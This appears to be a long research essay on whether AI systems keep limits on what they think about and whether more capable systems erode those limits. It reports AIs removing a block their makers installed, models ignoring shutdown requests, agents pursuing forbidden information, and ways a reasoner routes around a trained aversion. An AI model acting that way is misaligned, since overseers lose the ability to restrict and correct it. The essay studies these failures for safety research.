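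The AI then notices that its thinking stops whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences. The obvious explanation is that its makers wanted to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence might already have tampered with it, installed the block to hide the tampering, and be posing as its makers. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block. Its makers then have no control over how it defends itself against distant superintelligences. The post concludes that exclusions are probably "metastable", meaning they last only until something disturbs them, and that making the AI's own defences trustworthy would be better. Its author admits to having no idea how to do that, and to relying on a single scenario with obvious objections.

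It should matter a great deal whether the makers told the AI about the block. Suppose the AI considers it 50 times as likely that its makers installed the block as that an adversary did. Its makers would have told it nine times in ten, while an adversary could fake a convincing explanation one time in ten. If the AI finds a block that nobody has mentioned, the chance that an adversary put it there is

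0.9 / (0.9 + 50 × 0.1) ≈ 15%.

If it has received an explanation, the chance is

0.1 / (0.1 + 50 × 0.9) ≈ 0.2%.

If removing a hostile block would do ten times as much good as removing a genuine one would do harm, the AI should remove a block when the chance that it is hostile is above one in 11, or about 9%. It would therefore remove the unexplained block and keep the explained one. This makes the forum argument a good reason not to install secret blocks, but a much weaker one against a block the AI has known about from the start.

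The AI could be even more confident if it could verify where the block came from, for instance by checking a cryptographic signature. An adversary that controlled everything the AI perceived could fake the signature, but it could presumably also have tampered with the AI's goals and reasoning, so removing one block would achieve little. An adversary might even have planted the suspicion that makes the AI want to remove the block, since distant superintelligences can coerce an AI only if it thinks about them.

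The AI can't decide whether to keep the limit by doubting everything at once. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) points out that when a system changes the criterion it judges by, either the old criterion or another has to approve the change. The same people apparently supplied both the AI's goals and the limit, so if the AI trusts its goals enough to act on them, it needs a reason to trust the limit less.

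Experiments on shutdown requests suggest that verification affects whether current models comply. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents at work. On one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of genuine requests when it couldn't check who had sent them, but complied with all of them when the researchers named a trusted operator and provided a signature check. Some models still carried on after confirming that a request was genuine, often to finish the task, so removing an AI's suspicion doesn't remove its other reasons for ignoring a restriction.

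### Limits that an agent agrees with

People often keep limits that they could easily break. A doctor running a drug trial doesn't open the sealed envelopes that show which patients received the drug, because she knows that looking could bias her judgement and she wants the trial to give the right answer. Somebody looking after a friend's house doesn't read the diary in the desk, because they promised not to and they care about the friend's privacy.

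Thorstad gives a simpler example, a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to obey once its owner has asked. Similarly, an AI could have a use for some knowledge and still prefer not to seek it once its operators have asked it not to. The request is also evidence about the danger, and an AI that cares about the outcome has a reason to listen if its operators know something it doesn't.

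The best candidate for such a limit is not modelling the people who check the AI's work. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that reviewers' approval is weaker evidence about a design if the AI can predict what will impress them. An AI that wanted its reviewers to be able to catch its mistakes would have its own reason not to study the reviewers. This reason would be stronger for a more intelligent AI, which could mislead them more easily. An AI with this aim would also want its successor to keep the limit, since people would have to check the successor's work too.

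Knowing the reason for the limit would also help the AI decide whose thinking the limit covers. It wouldn't hire a consultant to find out what impresses its reviewers, because that would spoil the check as surely as finding out itself. It wouldn't object to a psychologist whose research never influenced its designs. The designer wouldn't have to foresee each of these cases and write a rule for it.

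There is a little evidence that explaining a request can change how current models respond to it. Thorstad describes an experiment in which three leading models often avoided being shut down in the middle of a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that this resistance disappeared when they told models that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace them. But a model may comply with a request it understands without caring about the reason, and none of these models was choosing what to build into a successor.

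This case for stability assumes that designers can get an AI to care about honest review. That is difficult, though a smaller problem than giving it every human value. In 2015, Soares and colleagues wanted a system that understood it might be flawed, but thought nobody was close to describing one formally.

An AI that agrees with a limit may later stop agreeing with it. In a forum discussion about *a system which needs a protected epistemic layer*, one participant expects a fairly intelligent AI to see why it should be careful about changing safeguards that keep its goals from corrupting its beliefs. A far more intelligent AI might find a better arrangement, and the participant would be content to let it make the change. But these safeguards protect true beliefs, which are useful for almost any goal. Because an epistemic exclusion keeps true beliefs out, an AI that valued accuracy would need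 a separate reason to keep the exclusion.

How long an AI keeps agreeing to a limit depends on why it agrees. A friend's wish for privacy is a good reason for a house-sitter not to snoop, however intelligent the house-sitter is. But an AI that avoids thinking about distant superintelligences because it might give in to their threats has a reason to do so only while it remains vulnerable to them. It would eventually want to know whether it was still vulnerable, and it could hardly find out without thinking about who might threaten it.

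## Can present language models leave a subject unthought?

Current language models can learn to stop reasoning when more of it would not help. Getting them not to think about a particular subject is harder. A developer can train a model to avoid the subject, withhold information about it, or instruct the model not to think about it. Instructing the model is the easiest method but the least effective, because an instruction affects what the model writes more than its internal processing.

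### Stopping to save effort

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. Suppose a model writes a chain of thought z for a question x whose right answer is y. The reward is

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

The first two terms measure how much more likely the model is to give the right answer with the chain of thought than without it. The last term subtracts a penalty for each token. With γ at 0.1, as in the paper, ten more tokens lower the reward by 1. If the logarithms are natural ones, those tokens offset that penalty only if they make the right answer at least 2.7 times as likely.

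De Sabbata and colleagues had a model write four chains of thought for each question, discarded those with below-average rewards, and trained the model on the rest. After five rounds, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters used 146 tokens of reasoning per question. When trained with a similar method that rewarded only correct answers, it used 215 tokens and was no more accurate. The models also learned to reason more where they needed to. A smaller Llama model wrote about half as much on questions it could have answered without reasoning as on the others.

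Training has given these models a habit of stopping at roughly the right point. They don't calculate the value of each computation as they go.

Users who simply ask for shorter reasoning have less success. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on instructions about how to reason, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. On average, the models followed the instructions in only 15.6% of their chains of thought, compared with 57.3% of their final answers when the same instructions applied there. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words of reasoning, and it exceeded the limit just by restating the request.

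Training one model on examples of reasoning that followed instructions raised its compliance only from 11% to 27%, but a more precise method has since done far better. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-32B reason until it broke an instruction, corrected the offending token or two, and let it continue, repeating this as needed. They then trained it to produce the corrections, not the rest of the text. Compliance on the *ReasonIF* tests rose from 13% to 97%, while the model's score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell from 61% to 59%.

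The training carried over only partly to kinds of instruction the model had not practised, where compliance rose from 2% to 34%. A version that learned from a fixed set of corrections reached 68% on the new instructions, but only 87% on the familiar ones. Developers can therefore train a model to follow a rule about its reasoning, but they can't count on it to follow rules it wasn't trained on. The rules in these tests also concern only the form of the reasoning, such as writing it in Chinese or without commas, and don't restrict what the model can think about.

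### Answering without reasoning

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, asked models not to reason at all. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. Users can switch off these models' built-in thinking mode, or in Gemini's case turn it down to a minimum. The researchers compared six settings:

- thinking mode on;
- thinking mode off;
- thinking mode off, with a request to think step by step;
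- thinking mode off, with permission for a very short lead-in but no explanation;
- thinking mode off, with an order to give the answer without any reasoning;
- thinking mode off, with the opening words "The answer is" already in place, so that the model had to continue from there.

Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether the text around each answer contained a step of reasoning. Five people labelled a sample independently, and on average they agreed with it 98.8% of the time. The share of replies with visible reasoning depended heavily on the type of question:

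| Type of question | Thinking mode off | Ordered to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The models disobeyed most on problems where reasoning helped most. In the five models whose thinking mode could be turned off completely, the order to answer directly lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on open-ended problems but hardly at all on yes-or-no questions. When Lei and colleagues supplied the opening words of the reply for DeepSeek and the Qwen models, accuracy on open-ended problems fell much further, from 84% with thinking mode off to 33%.

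The form of a question affected how often Qwen3-32B reasoned, even when the content stayed the same. With thinking mode off, the model reasoned visibly in 87% of its replies to a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the questions so that it only had to accept or reject a proposed answer, it reasoned in 37% of its replies and was about as accurate as before. When it had to produce the number itself, it reasoned in 90%.

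An agent that loses a little by thinking would behave in much the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that the models weigh gains against losses. They may simply have had far more practice working out sums in writing than answering them directly.

Lei and colleagues also measured only visible text. A model that immediately answers "50" to a geometry problem has still computed something inside its network, so researchers have to examine that computation to find out whether a model has left a subject unthought.

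### The white bear

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. The bear kept coming to mind. When the researchers later told these people to think about the bear, they thought of it more often than people who had been thinking about it from the start.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar inside Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 136 requests for 17 concepts, including weapons, fraud, religion and the white bear itself. Each request came in five versions. When the request was to describe an arctic environment, the plain version didn't refer to the bear, the second asked the model to include it, and the third told the model not to mention it. The fourth forbade any mention of, or allusion to, "a large white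 mammal living in arctic regions", and the fifth forbade something unrelated, such as flowers.

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether a text involves a particular concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes on sentences with and without each concept, then applied them while the model processed the five versions of each request. A probe's score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the concept is easier to recover from the activations.

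Forbidding a concept made it much easier to recover from the activations than leaving it out of the prompt did. At the last token, the largest difference was at layer 3, where the average score rose from 0.389 when the concept was left out to 0.667 when it was forbidden. With activations averaged over all the tokens, the largest difference was at layer 1, where the score rose from 0.160 to 0.792.

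Unlike the plain prompt, a prompt that forbids the white bear contains the words "white bear", so a probe that averages over all the tokens can detect those words even if the model makes no further use of them. The peak at layer 1 fits this explanation, since the network has hardly begun to process the words by then. The last-token result has a similar weakness, because in the example prompts the ban ends with the bear's name, while the request to include the bear ends with "description". At layer 3, that request scored only 0.366, slightly less than the plain prompt, so the score there seems to depend a good deal on how the sentence ends.

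The version with the description answers part of this objection. It never names the bear, yet the score rose by as much as 0.529, at the last layer. In two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, the peak rises were 0.526 and 0.481. The probes must therefore respond to more than the concept's name.

Understanding a ban on "large white arctic mammals" requires working out what the phrase refers to. The control therefore shows that the model understood the ban, but not that the ban kept the concept of the bear active. Testing whether the ban had that effect would require a prompt that gave the same description but forbade nothing.

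Ramnauth and Scassellati's results suggest that the words "do not" have little effect on the representation of what follows them. At the tokens associated with the concept, the last-layer score was 0.870 when the concept was requested and 0.846 when it was forbidden. They did not consistently find a stronger effect like Wegner's, in which forbidding a concept makes it more prominent than requesting it. Some parts of the network attended more to the concept when it was forbidden, but on average the network attended to it slightly less.

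Banning the concept had a small, hard-to-interpret effect on the model's writing. The texts scored 0.285 for closeness in meaning to the concept under the ban and 0.273 with the plain prompt. Banning an unrelated concept raised the score even more, to 0.297, so the ban on this particular concept can't explain the rise.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the model never named a concept when the prompt forbade it, but did so in 10% of its texts with the plain prompt. However, they excluded texts that broke the ban from their analysis, and their results for the ban cover only 375 of 408 texts. If the other 33 all broke the ban, the model named the forbidden concept in about 8% of texts, only slightly less often than with the plain prompt.

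Some models may even become more likely to use a word after being told not to. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 5,000 prompts that told them not to mention something. The forbidden word was often more probable shortly after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text, especially when text on a related subject followed the instruction. Part of the effect may come from the model having just read the word. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models tested, showed little of the effect or even the reverse.

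### Copying a sentence and thinking of aquariums

A better test is to look inside a model while it writes about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy out a sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote. Lindsey had already identified a pattern of activations for each word. At every token of the copied sentence, he measured how closely the model's activations matched that pattern, using the patterns for other, unrelated words as a baseline.

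In every model, the word's pattern was stronger on average after the instruction to think about the word than after the instruction not to, so the models could adjust their internal activity to some extent on request. But in most of them, the pattern stayed above the baseline even after the instruction not to think about the word.

Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Adding "don't" to a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" made much less difference, or none. These prompts also contain the word and a negation, so the models were apparently responding to what the prompt asked them to do.

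The nine models ranged from the Claude 3 family to Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. The older, less capable ones typically showed a larger difference between the two instructions. In the Claude 3 models, the word's pattern was still present at the final layer, just before the network produces its next token. Lindsey likens this to an impulse to say the word. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded to baseline by the final layer, so the thought had almost no effect on the output.

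The newer model was better at keeping a thought out of its output, but that doesn't mean it was better at avoiding the thought. An overseer who reads only the output would see the same copied sentence whether or not the model had the thought.

### Knowing something without using it

A silent thought matters more if it affects the model's decisions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues gave a model questions with their answers and asked it to write reasoning that led from each question to its answer. They wanted reasoning that someone without the answer could have produced, so in some cases they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

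After the instruction, the model borrowed slightly fewer words from the answer (the overlap score fell from 41.9 to 40.2), but the answer influenced its writing more. Peng and colleagues measured this influence as how much more certain the model was of each next token when it could see the answer than when it couldn't. This score rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

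Giving the model something else to do worked better. Peng and colleagues had it first outline abstract steps, such as planning, inference and evaluation, and then follow the outline. The overlap score fell to 30.3 and the influence score to 33.3. Similarly, in a second experiment by Wegner and his colleagues, people who had a red Volkswagen to think about instead were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards.

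Researchers who test forecasting sometimes ask a model to pretend it knows nothing after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that this works fairly well for direct questions. If the date is in 2022, for example, the model should name Joe Biden as the current US president. Three models correctly changed their answers in about 82.5% of such cases.

They succeeded only about 19.2% of the time when the later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model limited to information through 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because that information doesn't include the pandemic that delayed them until 2021. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reported better results with prompts built around recall, with the largest gains on indirect questions like this one.

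Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting competitions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some outcomes came before the end of every model's training data, and others came after it. If the models could ignore what they had learned about the earlier outcomes, they would forecast both groups equally well. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

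The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. Despite the instruction, DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek did slightly worse.

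The models' written reasoning gave almost no sign of the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for a chain of thought, more than 98% of the chains contained no reference to anything after the cut-off date. The models were like someone who has watched the match and tries to bet as if they hadn't. They can avoid mentioning the score, but they find it hard to choose odds that they would have chosen without knowing it. Models trained specifically to reason did worse on this test, although they did better on the indirect questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*

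The best current models are much better at keeping information they have out of their answers. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a model plays a character in a game, and its prompt contains facts the character can't know. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion asks the character, who doesn't speak Spanish, what the mechanics said. Zhang wrote each scene in two versions with different secrets, which made it possible to subtract lucky guesses.

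Eleven open models, none larger than 40 billion parameters, usually gave the secret away. They did so at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing when the character couldn't understand the speech, and 72 points above when the character couldn't hear it. Most of the models could correctly say what the character was able to perceive, so they broke the limit despite understanding it. The secrets also affected what the characters did. When four of the models chose between two places to search, changing the secret shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

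Five of six proprietary models, among them GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed within 9 points of guessing in the main tests. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used speech its character couldn't understand and scored 26 points above guessing, which fell to 3 when Zhang let it reason for longer. Changes to the prompt's wording and layout weakened this restraint in two models, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

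This is the best evidence that a strong model can stay within a limit stated in its prompt, at least in its output. It doesn't show what the model does with the secret internally, and outside researchers can't apply probes to these models because the developers don't release the networks.

Zhang also tried leaving the secret out of the prompt, so that it contained only what the character could observe. The leaks stopped, and the character could still report everything it was entitled to know. Filtering training data withholds information in the same way. If a designer can tell in advance which facts a task doesn't need, withholding them is safer than asking the model to ignore them.

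## Does growing capability wear such limits down?

A limit on an AI's inquiry can fail even if the AI never decides to remove it, because a limit that holds in one model may not hold in a more capable successor. Developers usually train newer models harder for results, and people give them harder tasks. Newer models also usually reason more generally, so a method they learned in one subject helps them in another. Any of these changes could weaken the limit. It matters which one does, because developers can change what they reward and which tasks they hand over, but competing developers are unlikely to choose a system that reasons worse.

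### An aversion to multiplying by 7

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a general reasoner will tend to find ways around an aversion it acquired in training. He wrote about AI systems trained not to deceive people, but the argument applies to any thought developers try to train away.

An example from arithmetic shows how growing capability could wear such a limit down. An AI orders floor tiles, and its developers have trained it never to multiply by 7, so it stops whenever it is about to work out a product such as 7 × 48. As long as it knows only the multiplication tables, the training succeeds, and the AI can't tell how many tiles will cover a floor with 7 rows of 48.

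Then it learns from other work that doubling is a quick way to build up a large total. One row takes 48 tiles, two rows take 96 and four rows take 192, so the floor needs

48 + 96 + 192 = 336.

Later it picks up some algebra, including the rule that the product of two numbers is a quarter of the difference between the square of their sum and the square of their difference:

((48 + 7)² − (48 − 7)²) / 4 = (3,025 − 1,681) / 4 = 336.

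Neither calculation multiplies anything by 7, so neither sets off the aversion.

The AI is averse to one particular thought, but the answer is useful however the AI reaches it, because the floor needs 336 tiles. The more general methods the AI has, the more ways it can reach that answer. The developers could also train it to avoid doubling and squares, but it needs them for other work. Soares argues that an AI can learn to avoid a particular thought without much harm to its abilities, but that training it not to recombine useful methods in new ways would cripple it.

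The mathematician that wasn't supposed to know whether 333 is prime could have worked it out from the start, whereas the tile-ordering AI's limit works at first and fails later. Early success is therefore weak evidence that the limit will last. Soares compares this to people who would never stab a line of civilians but might drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. The failure can also be sudden. The AI might gradually get better at doubling over a thousand harmless sums, then one day use doubling on a floor with 7 rows.

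A capable AI might also discover the aversion. It multiplies by 6 and by 8 without trouble but always stops at 7. When it checks the answer it got by doubling, it finds it had all the knowledge it needed. An AI that is good at finding faults in its own work would probably consider this a fault.

Soares sees two ways out. One is to change the facts so that the AI gains nothing from the forbidden thought. If the supplier sold a ready-made pack for every floor with 7 rows, the AI would have no use for the product, at least until it got a new task.

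The other is to ensure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that leads to the forbidden conclusion. Soares thinks this is possible in principle, but only for developers who understand the AI's thinking very well. They would probably need to approve the subjects it thinks about and have it report every new combination of methods that sharply raises its expected success. They would also need a large staff to review the reports.

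### Could the AI come to want the limit?

Soares had imagined the AI getting around an aversion by translating a whole problem into an abstract form. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft of the essay, asked why the AI's nearest workaround would be so elaborate, and expected something far more mundane. Soares thought this was a fair question. It matters because a mundane workaround would be more likely to appear during training, when developers could still correct it.

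Steven Byrnes, who had proposed the self-unaware oracle, replied that the AI in Soares's story applies its intelligence only to its task. An AI that wanted to keep the limit as strongly as it wanted to finish the task, and approved of wanting this, would apply its intelligence to both. For example, it would check whether adding 48, 96 and 192 was just another way of multiplying by 7, and would be glad to have caught the mistake.

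Byrnes described how an aversion might grow into such a desire. Someone who burns a hand on a stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely, so the thought of wanting to touch it becomes unpleasant too, and the person now prefers not to want to.

A desire to finish the task and a desire to keep the limit would sometimes conflict, but one of them needn't drive out the other. Byrnes gave the example of an agent with the utility function log A + log B. If the agent has one unit of effort and puts x of it into A and the rest into B, it gets

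log x + log(1 − x),

which is highest when x is one half. As the effort put into B approaches zero, the utility falls without limit. By its present standard, then, the agent would lose a great deal by ceasing to care about B.

Byrnes didn't know how to train an AI to develop an aversion in this way, and he thought that simply punishing it for bad thoughts would probably fail. Another participant in the discussion expected the AI's desire to succeed at its task to override the aversion. Developers can reward success directly, but they have only crude detectors for the large, ill-defined class of thoughts that a limit rules out. An AI that examined itself would find a clear goal and a set of reflexes, and it would probably treat the reflexes as obstacles to the goal. Byrnes saw no reason why the desire to succeed must always have the advantage, but he found it plausible that punishments are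 less likely than rewards to produce desires that the AI approves of.

If the critic is right, a limit should last longer when it is easy to define. A ban on multiplying by 7 is easy to define, and an AI that wanted to obey it could recognise most disguised forms of that multiplication. It is much less clear what a ban on modelling human minds would cover.

A third participant suggested having the AI check whole plans, including any plan to get round the limit. Honest business partners, for instance, wouldn't evade their own rules by hiring a contractor to carry out whatever a blind search turned up. The reply was that such a check works only if it improves as fast as the AI does, so it has to draw on all of the AI's intelligence, and that getting an AI to care that much about a check is as hard as giving it any other goal. That seems right, but developers would face the same difficulty with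 anything they wanted a very capable AI to care about.

### Reopening the question

Long projects could undermine a limit in a different way. An agent that works for weeks needs to be good at *stepping back*, which means abandoning an approach that is not working and returning to the goal behind it to choose a new approach. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that this skill could lead an agent to reconsider the aims its developers wanted it to leave alone. *Unreflective alignment* is good behaviour that lasts only as long as the AI doesn't think hard about its own values.

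In a hypothetical case, an agent has to cut a shop's delivery costs. It decides to plan better routes, so it starts writing a routing program, which requires correcting an error in a map. While correcting the map, it learns that a courier firm has halved its prices. Should it carry on?

Lucassen and colleagues propose a test that they call the *counterfactual priority change* criterion. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the agent's aims, from the highest down to its present task. Let plan(I; g₁, …, gᵢ) be the task it would choose if it kept only the first i aims and planned again with all its current information I. The agent should step back if and only if

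plan(I; g₁, …, gᵢ) ≠ gₙ for some i < n.

If the agent replanned with the aim of writing a routing program, it would still correct the map, but if it kept only the aim of cutting delivery costs, it would call the courier. The criterion is therefore met, and the agent should stop working on the map. An agent wastes time if it steps back when the criterion isn't met, because it arrives at the same task as before, or if it fails to step back when the criterion is met, because it continues work that it would drop if it thought about it.

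Checking every aim before every action would be slow, so Lucassen and colleagues expect real agents only to approximate the criterion, and to do so more closely as they become more capable. The skill is useful in every subject and for mistakes of every size, from a mistaken step in a proof to an unproductive research programme. Training therefore gives the agent a lot of varied practice, and the agent is likely to learn the skill in a general form.

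Now suppose that one of the agent's highest aims is to do what the shop's owner wants without modelling customers' minds. Simulating the customers would show who will be at home to take a parcel, which would save many wasted trips. If the agent would drop the restriction after thinking about it, planning again from above that aim would change what it does now. This meets the criterion, so an agent that follows the criterion will reconsider the restriction and drop it, losing the limit as it becomes a better planner.

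The argument applies only to limits that the agent would give up if it examined them. An agent that would still want the limit after reflection can reconsider it as often as it likes without giving it up.

Lucassen himself pointed out that people seem to be a counterexample. They notice at once that a key doesn't fit, but they may spend decades in a career without asking whether they want it. If AI systems are similar, a limit among their highest aims might last even in a very capable system. One reader answered that people seldom reconsider their lives because their life plans seldom fail outright, whereas an AI doing difficult research would fail all the time.

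If an agent tries three approaches to each aim before it gives up and moves one level higher, it will reconsider an aim four levels above its current attempts after 3⁴ = 81 failures. An agent with easy work may never fail that often, but one that spends months on an unsolved problem probably will.

Lucassen accepted that this weakened the comparison with people. He had been about to say that failures in his own research had never made him question whether to do research at all, then realised they had. But he didn't think the point was fatal. Developers could train an agent to notice small mistakes quickly and large ones slowly, and restart it whenever it got stuck. They would lose some efficiency but keep the agent away from its highest aims. A critic doubted that this would still work after the agent had spent six months on an impossible problem, when the restriction itself was blocking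 a solution.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Lucassen and colleagues tested parts of their argument on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. To study stepping back, they gave the models quadratic equations that don't factorise neatly and told them to try factorising first. For example, no two whole numbers multiply to 7 and add up to 6, so a model given x² − 6x + 7 = 0 has to give up on factorising and use the quadratic formula.

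Lucassen and colleagues asked each model at regular points in its written reasoning whether it should change its approach, and compared the answers with the point where it actually did. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would answer yes only at that point. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. This suggests the more capable model followed the criterion more closely. But the answers depended a good deal on the wording of the question, and the researchers had to choose one arbitrarily.

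A second test measured how well models adapt their choices to new information. The models chose repeatedly among three levers whose payouts varied randomly around averages of 50, 100 and 150. The results showed no clear trend with capability. GPT-3.5 did worst, but none of the three versions of GPT-4 was consistently best, and no model reliably settled on the best lever.

In the last experiment, Lucassen and colleagues looked for circular preferences, such as preferring card A to card B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with these preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with the card they started with. The models chose between pairs of cards from the game *Dominion*, and GPT-4 had far fewer of these cycles than GPT-3.5. When asked whether to keep a remaining cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, whereas GPT-3.5 sometimes kept it.

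According to the paper's abstract, more capable models show greater preference instability. But more capable models have fewer cycles, which means their preferences are more stable. GPT-4's readiness to remove its remaining cycles fits the abstract's claim better, but making preferences about playing cards consistent is very different from abandoning a limit. Lucassen and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in cycles is hard to interpret. More capable models might be approaching stable preferences that still allow people to correct them, or stable preferences that don't.

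### Questions without answers

Of the three pressures, training for results has the best evidence. Most of that evidence comes from testing models on questions they should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, the model has to work out how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. A good reply points out that the weight is missing.

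Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on. Reasoning training reduced correct refusals by 24% on average. It reduced them even in mathematics and science, where it made the models' other answers more accurate. Model size made almost no difference, although the Llama models tested ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Another family of models helps identify the cause, because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Correct refusals became more common in most situations during the early stages, but less common in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and "I can't tell" scores 0, so a model trained on this reward learns to guess.

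As Kirichenko and colleagues raised one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy rose, but its refusals either didn't improve or became rarer. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to decline it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Ordinary reinforcement learning made a model better at detecting missing information and at declining, but it still often answered after detecting that information was missing.

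Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models from six families were worse at declining than people were. The models needed at most about a quarter of their chain of thought to notice that information was missing, and then kept going. To discourage this, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with the reward

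0.5 + 0.5 × c − 0.5 × (n − k) / n.

Here c is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the chain of thought, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 but declines only after 40 sentences earns 0.625. If it declines straight after sentence 10, it earns 1. The training improved the models' ability to decline by 14.7% on average and made their reasoning 44% shorter. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three percentage points.

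*Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewarded a model for declining to answer. After this training, the 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions at least as well as much larger models. So the damage comes largely from what developers reward, and they can undo much of it.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves that declining needn't conflict with training for results. If declining earns a fixed reward r, a model that quits whenever it expects less than r from continuing will earn, on average, at least as much as it would have without quitting. It will earn more on average if continuing is ever worth less than r.

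A ban on thinking about a subject is harder to protect because, under the same rule, a model should continue whenever it expects the forbidden thought to earn more than r, the reward for declining. Training for results therefore works against an epistemic exclusion even when r is set correctly.

### When more reasoning helps

The evidence about more general reasoning is mixed. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that models were more likely to choose honesty over deception when they reasoned first. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise of up to $100,000. The models answered either immediately or after up to 64 sentences of reasoning, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. This was true of Gemini 3 Flash and of several sizes of model from the Gemma, Qwen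 and Olmo families.

The arguments in the chains of thought don't fully explain the result. Another model that read the reasoning could identify about 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Rewording the dilemma or running the model again also reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning moves a model towards its most stable answer, which in these models is usually the honest one.

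If that explanation is right, reasoning might strengthen a limit that is already a model's habit and weaken one it has barely learned. The dilemmas don't test this, because the models had nothing to gain by finding anything out. Tests with forbidden information have given conflicting results. Longer reasoning helped one model keep secrets in Zhang's role-playing scenes, but models trained to reason did worse in Li and colleagues' forecasting experiments. None of these studies tested for the process Soares describes, in which a model gets around an aversion with a method it learned elsewhere.

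Harder tasks are the least tested of the three pressures. When Lei and colleagues told models not to reason, the models failed to follow the instruction most often on open-ended mathematics, but the form of the questions may have mattered more than their difficulty.

Agents now have far more opportunity to fail and reconsider than GPT-4 had with its quadratic equations. Current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks, according to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents pursued information they were not meant to seek in tests in July 2026. This behaviour would be expected if hard tasks wear limits down, but training for results could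 also produce it.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train a model to leave one subject alone, then, without further training, give it increasingly hard tasks in which that subject would help. They could also train copies of the model to get results on tasks of constant difficulty. If Lucassen's argument is right, the first model should break its limit mostly after a long run of failures.

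## What does closing a subject cost in science?

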